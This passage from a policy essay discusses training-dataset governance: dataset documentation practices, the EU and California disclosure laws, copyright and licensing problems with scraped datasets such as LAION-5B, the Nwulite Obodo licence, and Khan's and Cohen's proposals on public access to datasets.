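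Other information was less complete. More than half of the papers reused material that someone else had already collected, and Wu and colleagues often could not tell whether the makers had scraped it or downloaded it in some other way. Only 96 papers (40 per cent) discussed ethics. Those that dealt with privacy mostly described removing names and faces, and seldom considered what rights the makers owed the people in the data, which is Khan's question. Makers distributed 44 of the datasets from personal or laboratory websites and 32 from Google Drive, where they had no built-in way to record changes between versions. The review covers practice up to 2023, so it is a poor guide to current practice. Wu and colleagues thought papers elsewhere probably reported less, because this track had detailed submission requirements.

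Orr and Crawford (2024) help explain the gaps in *The social construction of datasets*. They interviewed 18 dataset makers in 2022, including people who had worked on Common Crawl, C4 and LAION-5B. The sample was not representative, and employees of private companies were generally reluctant to take part. The makers tended to place responsibility with their lawyers or with whoever used the data. One of C4's makers said of the nine-person team that "none of us was the dataset person". The maker also said the team took its list of obscene words unchanged because editing it would have meant imposing their own beliefs. Using the list unchanged was also a choice, and it disadvantaged the people whose pages were removed.

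The lawyers rarely examined the contents of a dataset. Some told makers to publish links instead of images, partly so that people could still take their pictures down. Google's lawyers would not let the C4 team publish its dataset but allowed instructions for rebuilding it. Makers who passed responsibility to users could not make them accept it. Common Crawl's engineer told Orr and Crawford that there was "no practical way to enforce our terms of use".

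These interviews support Khan more than the NeurIPS figures do. Makers paid close attention to copyright licences because they knew breaking one could get them sued. They were vaguer about consent and privacy, where nobody had told them what they had to do. Clearer duties would probably change how they work, though the practice of releasing datasets as lists of links suggests that some would look for a form of release the duties didn't cover.

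The interviews also contain a good argument against leaving disclosure to individual makers. One maker said that reviewers copy the limitations a paper admits into their reasons for rejecting it. So a maker who is frank about a dataset's faults may have a harder time getting published than one who keeps quiet. This disadvantage would be smaller if every maker had to answer the same questions.

### Objections to the mechanisms

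King's remark that large technology companies developed most of these mechanisms fits two of the three described here. All of Hutchinson's co-authors gave Google addresses, and Gebru, Morgenstern and a third co-author did much of their work on datasheets at Microsoft. King doesn't think this makes the mechanisms invalid, but she argues that academics and civil society groups have had too little access to data and computing power to test or improve them. She recommends public investment in that access and trials under a regulator's supervision.

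The proposal from Jernite and colleagues is a partial exception. Most of the group worked at universities and nonprofits, although several worked for Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool. They still concluded that public repositories, including Hugging Face's, cannot provide the oversight they wanted, because these sites rely on uploaders to govern themselves. The lawyers' changes to the datasheet are better evidence for King's concern, since they show how a company's fear of liability can shape a form that others then adopt as a standard.

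King also doubts that documentation is enough. Even a full account of the training data may not explain a particular decision to a consumer, so the job applicant rejected by a model could read every datasheet and still not know why. A right to have one's data deleted is of limited use when hundreds or thousands of organisations are collecting it. King wants both individual rights and rules that restrict data collection.

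Rita Matulionyte, a law professor at Macquarie University in Australia, raises more practical problems in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (2026), where she assesses three ways of informing copyright owners about training data. One is to publish the dataset. Owners could then search it for their works, but small owners may lack the skill, and a web address rarely reveals who holds the rights. Publication also exposes any personal data in the files. A search tool, such as Have I Been Trained? for LAION's datasets, helps owners, but a tool that lets the friend find a photograph by name would let anyone else find it too.

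Companies also object that their training data is a trade secret. Matulionyte quotes the scholar Han, who calls it the "secret recipe" of their AI and fears that forced disclosure would reduce the incentive to build good models. Matulionyte accepts this for carefully selected private collections, but argues that trade secret law protects information because it has commercial value, and that avoiding lawsuits or bad publicity doesn't count as commercial value. A company that admits to using a public dataset gives its competitors nothing they could not already download. Stability AI named LAION-5B as the source for its early image generators, but was vaguer about the training data for each later version. Matulionyte suspects that lawsuits have led to the general decline in openness. If she is right, the cases over training data have made it harder for later claimants to find out what a company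 used.

Summaries avoid most of the problems with secrecy and privacy, but they may give owners too little information. In Matulionyte's example, an author who reads in a summary that a dataset contains 11,000 books from a certain website still wouldn't know whether their own book was among them. Her third option is certification, in which a confidential body checks that the makers have cleared all the rights. This could work for a small licensed collection, but it is close to impossible for billions of scraped items, because the certifier often couldn't identify the owner and would have to decide questions on which courts in different countries disagree.

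Her own proposal would let companies choose among these measures under a code of practice, as long as the result gave copyright owners enough information to act on. Dataset makers would describe their datasets and record the source, author and licence of each item where possible and reasonable. Organisations that train models would document what they used, and companies selling the models would be accountable to the public. In exchange, companies that made a reasonable effort would have limited liability if they missed something.

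This is one of the more concrete versions of what Khan asks for, because it gives dataset makers specific duties. But it serves copyright owners much better than data subjects. Owners could complain to an authority or sue if a company disclosed too little. The friend in the photograph would benefit mainly from the rule that companies avoid exposing personal information, and would have no comparable right to learn how companies had used that information.

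### The EU and California rules

Two disclosure laws have already been enacted, and both rely on summaries. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. A provider can list the main datasets and describe its other sources in prose. The European Commission issued a template in July 2025, and its AI Office supervises compliance. Matulionyte reads the duty as serving only copyright owners. The Act's preamble refers more broadly to "parties with legitimate interests", which could include data subjects, but they couldn't learn from a list of large datasets whether they were in one.

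California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation on their websites. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets, covering their sources or owners, how they serve the system's purpose, whether they contain copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law doesn't apply to other kinds of AI, such as face recognition, so it would not require a company like Clearview to describe the photographs its matching system uses.

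Under the laws as passed, both duties are in force as of December 2026. California's began in January 2026. The EU's began in August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Both laws place the duty on companies that offer AI models or systems. Neither covers a team that only compiles and releases a dataset, which is the part of the gap Khan cares about most. A company that trained a generative model on CommonPool might have to name it, but anyone who saw the name would have to search the dataset themselves. Matulionyte describes a 2024 US bill, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, that would have come closer to filling this gap. It would have required anyone who created a training dataset for generative AI to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in it. The bill lapsed when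 that Congress ended in January 2025.

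## Licences, terms of use and public access to datasets

The disclosure laws do not cover teams that only compile datasets, so those teams mostly set their own rules through the licence or terms of use attached to a download, and many set hardly any. In the AI Now essay, Khan noted that anyone could download some benchmark datasets without agreeing to terms, and that ImageNet came with a notice she called "brief and somewhat vague". By then people had used ImageNet to train systems for surveillance and for identifying military targets.

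Khan objects that when everyone can take a dataset without conditions, it can be misused, and its makers' choices become the default for whatever others build with it. Missing terms also hurt the people in the data. Someone who wants to contest the use of a photograph has no terms to invoke and must go to court, which doesn't help in a country without a suitable law. Khan asks how a dataset can be open if these people "are closed to meaningful action when harmed".

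Her other example is traditional knowledge, the subject of her 2018 white paper on Creative Commons. An open licence gives everyone permission in advance to copy and share a work, and often to adapt it. Suppose a visiting researcher records a community's ceremonial song and releases the recording under such a licence. The researcher probably owns the copyright in the recording, so the licence is valid, and strangers may put the song in an advertisement or a dataset. The community never agreed to this and can't withdraw the permission. Khan adds that people online easily mislabel traditional knowledge as public domain, meaning free of copyright, which takes away whatever say the community had.

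### What a dataset licence covers

Only someone with the right to refuse a use can license it, so someone who compiles a dataset from other people's work has little to license. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, explain that some countries give the compiler rights in the arrangement of the material, but that these rights don't let the compiler change the licences of the items inside. Their example is Dolma, a text dataset from the research institute AI2. Its open licence doesn't make the texts themselves free to use, although many people think it does. Similarly, even if LAION gave its list of links to everyone, the photographer from the charity run would still own the picture.

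A licence can still cover what the makers added, such as labels, and set conditions for people who download the dataset. About 8,000 datasets on Hugging Face carry Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid particular harmful uses. But somebody has to find violators and take action against them. Baack and colleagues advise makers to write terms of use only if they have a clear way to enforce them. Common Crawl's engineer admitted that his organisation had no clear way to enforce its terms.

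Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, found that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the scraped images in LAION-5B, or under 585,000 out of 5.85 billion, are clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, cite a looser figure from the same research: fewer than one entry in 1,000 has any licence information.

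Using the other images is not necessarily illegal. Fair use or a mining exception may cover them, and some are probably in the public domain without a label. Conversely, an ordinary copyrighted article with one borrowed, openly licensed photograph may look open as a whole, because software can see that a web page links to an open licence but can't tell which item on the page the licence covers.

The researchers also asked what would happen if dataset makers kept only images with clear permission. In an earlier description of the project, *Licensing, Copyright and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Dalaud and Shcherbakov (2024) planned to compare this subset with the full dataset and estimate how the things depicted would change. The researchers found that filtering by licence greatly shrinks the dataset and severely biases it. The bias is plausible, because people who attach licences to their pictures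 are unlikely to be typical of everyone who posts pictures. Using everything except what creators have opted out was more practical and distorted the data less.

That is a good argument against requiring a licence for every image, but a weaker one for opt-outs as a protection. Opt-outs may cause little distortion partly because few people know about or use them. Heavier use could create its own bias. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), a study of AI-crawler blocking on the million most visited websites, warns of a relative over-representation of politically hyperpartisan sources.

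Opt-outs also have practical faults. Open Future's *LAION Round 2*, an analysis of the Kneschke appeal, points out that crawlers still need a shared vocabulary for reading an owner's wishes. An internet standards group is working on one. Even a clear refusal may come too late, since LAION says in *Questions, answered* that it can't act on past releases that people share as torrents. Opt-outs designed for creators also give no choice to people who appear in someone else's photograph.

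Makers could instead use only material that requires no permission. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of 12.4 million images, all in the public domain or released by their owners without conditions. LAION-5B has about 470 times as many images.

### A licence with different terms for richer users

Even when the makers own what they release, a standard open licence may not serve them. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, illustrate this with a story based on conversations with African researchers and start-ups. Four colleagues and their collaborators build a dataset for 20 African languages. Their funder releases it under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives all rights. A global technology company then uses the dataset to build a translation tool, which it sells at a price that local schools and the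 people who contributed their language can't afford. Everyone has the same right to use the data, but only the company has the computers and staff to exploit it quickly.

In 2024 Okorie and Omino developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence with other researchers to deal with this. It is one document with different conditions for two groups:

| User | Conditions |
|---|---|
| In or from Africa or another developing country | Share any modified version with others in those countries under the same licence; make commercial use only outside those countries |
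| Anyone else | The same obligation to share, plus a benefit that the community providing the data may require |

The benefit can be money, access to computers, or a role for the dataset's creators in building the product. This is closer to what Khan wanted than CC0 is, because the community can decide what it needs in return.

The commercial condition is odd, however. Okorie and Omino say that African users "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". One of the four colleagues in their story runs a language-technology start-up. Under this rule she could sell a Setswana translation tool in London but not in Gaborone, where people need it most. The rule protects local people from paying for what they helped to make, but it also stops a local firm from selling to them. Geography is also an imprecise measure of wealth, and Okorie and Omino accept that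 sector-based terms might suit some datasets better.

The licence also can't be added to a scraped dataset unless the licensor has rights in the material. Once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, and the licence doesn't provide for hosts who control access, as the Data Stewardship Organization does. Okorie and Omino therefore want governments to set and enforce a standard for all AI developers who use other people's datasets. They also ask funders to stop dictating which open licence their grantees must use, a change that would have helped the four colleagues before anyone downloaded the data.

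### Khan's case for access

The Nwulite Obodo licence limits what rich companies can take from an open dataset. Khan (2026), in *Access to Datasets*, worries that fewer datasets will be open. Commercial scraping overwhelms open repositories such as Wikipedia with automated traffic. Reddit and various digital archives have responded by restricting scrapers, which protects their servers but shrinks the part of the web that everyone can use. Companies with enough resources can still compile proprietary datasets. Khan fears that "a few private actors" will end up controlling knowledge.

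Cooper and colleagues describe major AI companies signing exclusive licensing deals with content providers, so that material once open to everyone goes to one buyer. Baack and colleagues note that current blocking tools let website owners control who crawls their sites, but not how the data is used. Many owners therefore block Common Crawl along with all other crawlers, although researchers and nonprofits depend on it. Large companies can still pay to license data from a site that blocks crawlers, which university groups usually can't afford to do.

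Khan proposes making access to datasets a public good, provided by libraries and other public institutions. Her main example is Harvard University's Institutional Data Initiative, which she says released over a million books in more than 250 languages in the summer of 2025. Harvard counts 983,004 released volumes, all of which it had identified as public domain. Compared with a web scrape, such a collection has known origins and covers many languages. It also means developers don't need to use pirated copies, at least of old books.

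The example is harder to extend to newer books. Baack and colleagues cite a New York Public Library estimate that about 480,000 books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because their copyrights weren't renewed, but nobody has yet identified the titles. Google scanned many of the world's digitized books with partner libraries, and even those it considers public domain aren't available for unrestricted bulk download. Open Future's *LAION vs Kneschke* argues that nonprofit research organisations should be free to build public training datasets even if companies later use them, but the EU's research exception covers copying works but not sharing them with others. LAION avoided this problem by publishing links, which a European library couldn't do with scans of books that exist nowhere else online.

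Library datasets would also relieve only part of the strain on websites. A developer who can download a million books at once has no reason to crawl for them. But Cooper and colleagues attribute much of the current traffic to bots that fetch pages in real time, often ignoring opt-outs. Tools that use the latest Wikipedia articles or news reports will still visit those sites.

Khan's recommendations are for platforms and policymakers. Her abstract lists issues they need to settle, including norms for public-interest use, data governance, and uncertainty around copyright and licensing, but it doesn't give specific rules. *Access to Datasets* is still at the conference stage; Cleveland State lists it as a 2026 paper for a panel on new intellectual property scholarship at the American law schools' annual meeting.

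### Open licensing and infrastructure

The Mozilla Foundation and EleutherAI brought 30 researchers and practitioners together in June 2024 to work out how to build open datasets for language models. Baack and colleagues, who wrote up the result, share Khan's concern about concentration. Their first principle is that a handful of companies should not control research on language models. Their other principles include reproducible methods, more languages and cultures, long-term preservation, and "reciprocity", the idea that people who supply data should get something back.

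They are more exact than Khan about what "open" means. In their lowest tier, the makers document a dataset well enough for others to rebuild something similar. In the middle tier, people can also download it, but the makers promise nothing about licences. In the top tier, anyone may use, change and share the dataset and everything in it for any purpose. The Nwulite Obodo licence would not meet the top tier's standard because it treats users differently. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can still be open if everyone gets some access. The disagreement matters because a licence that allows anyone to use a dataset for any purpose also allows surveillance companies to use it however they like.

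Baack and colleagues don't insist on the top tier for every dataset. Some workshop participants had restricted access to datasets because the people represented in them asked for it, and small, personal collections such as recordings of living singers may need the same restriction. The group also admits that its aims can conflict. If people can withdraw their data at any time, researchers can't keep using an identical dataset to check each other's results. The recommendations are voluntary, so they would not bind a company that prefers to keep its data secret.

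Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, wants binding rules. In *Public Utility for What?*, she argues that the very large datasets behind generative AI are becoming infrastructure, like roads or power grids. People build on them and stop noticing the choices that shaped them until something breaks. She blames those choices for invented facts and antisocial content in AI output. Platforms reward posts that hold attention, so material from the open web over-represents conspiracy theories, stunts and advertising, and models learn from it.

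Cohen's discussion of public utilities is directly relevant to Khan's proposal, although she isn't responding to Khan. Utility regulators traditionally make sure customers can get electricity on fair terms, but largely let the company choose between coal and solar power. By analogy, a law guaranteeing access to datasets could give every university the same bad data large companies already have. Cohen doesn't think copyright licensing would fix this either, because much of the bad content is copyrighted too and a company could pay for it.

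Khan proposes mandatory disclosure of where datasets come from and how their makers structured them, but not publication of their full contents. She would also exclude three kinds of training data: behavioural data about what people engage with, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake accounts. She models this approach on the regulation of hazardous chemicals, which starts where manufacturers introduce the substance.

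Cohen's proposal goes further than Khan's and would be much harder to carry out. Engagement data has already shaped widely used datasets, for example through EleutherAI's filter based on Reddit votes. A regulator would have to decide whether the ban covered such a filter, and whether it also covered the pages the filter selected. Cohen sets aside the First Amendment, which she thinks should not be a serious obstacle, but American companies would certainly raise it. Her argument about what access alone can't do is persuasive, but the effect of her three exclusions on real models is untested. She agrees with Khan about libraries, which she describes as a tested way of organising knowledge for the public.

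### Who sets the terms

Khan's distrust of openness in 2021 and her call for more access in 2026 are mostly consistent, because both times she objects to leaving the public, or the community that supplied the material, without a say. In the 2021 essay, dataset makers and powerful companies decide what happens to material that came from other people. In the 2026 draft, companies with money and platforms under strain decide who can still get data. Even in 2021, she called openness a way to collaborate and innovate as well as a source of inequality. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mehtab Khan*, a profile page at Harvard, lists both access to knowledge and the governance of cultural property among her recent subjects.

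Libraries would still have to deal with some conflict between broad access and control over how materials are used. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* (2026) criticises a protocol that makes "institutional control" the organizing principle for the use of special collections. It argues that libraries stand for broad access and should not be "gatekeepers who condition access on how materials will ultimately be used". A library that followed this strictly would have to give a collection of portraits to Clearview as readily as to a historian. *Research Library Collections and AI* describes how institutions also try to repair relationships with communities whose materials earlier collectors took in harmful ways, and document where those materials came from.

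The sensible compromise is to set terms according to the material. Baack and colleagues advise against restrictions on public-domain works but accept them for personal or community collections. This works for an old novel or a living singer's recordings, but it doesn't settle how to treat a nineteenth-century missionary's book of sacred songs, which a large university library might own. The book qualifies for free release because its copyright has expired, yet the community whose songs it contains may never have agreed to their publication. Treating access as a public good doesn't resolve that conflict. The library would have to ask the community before releasing the scan, because it could not recall the copies afterwards.
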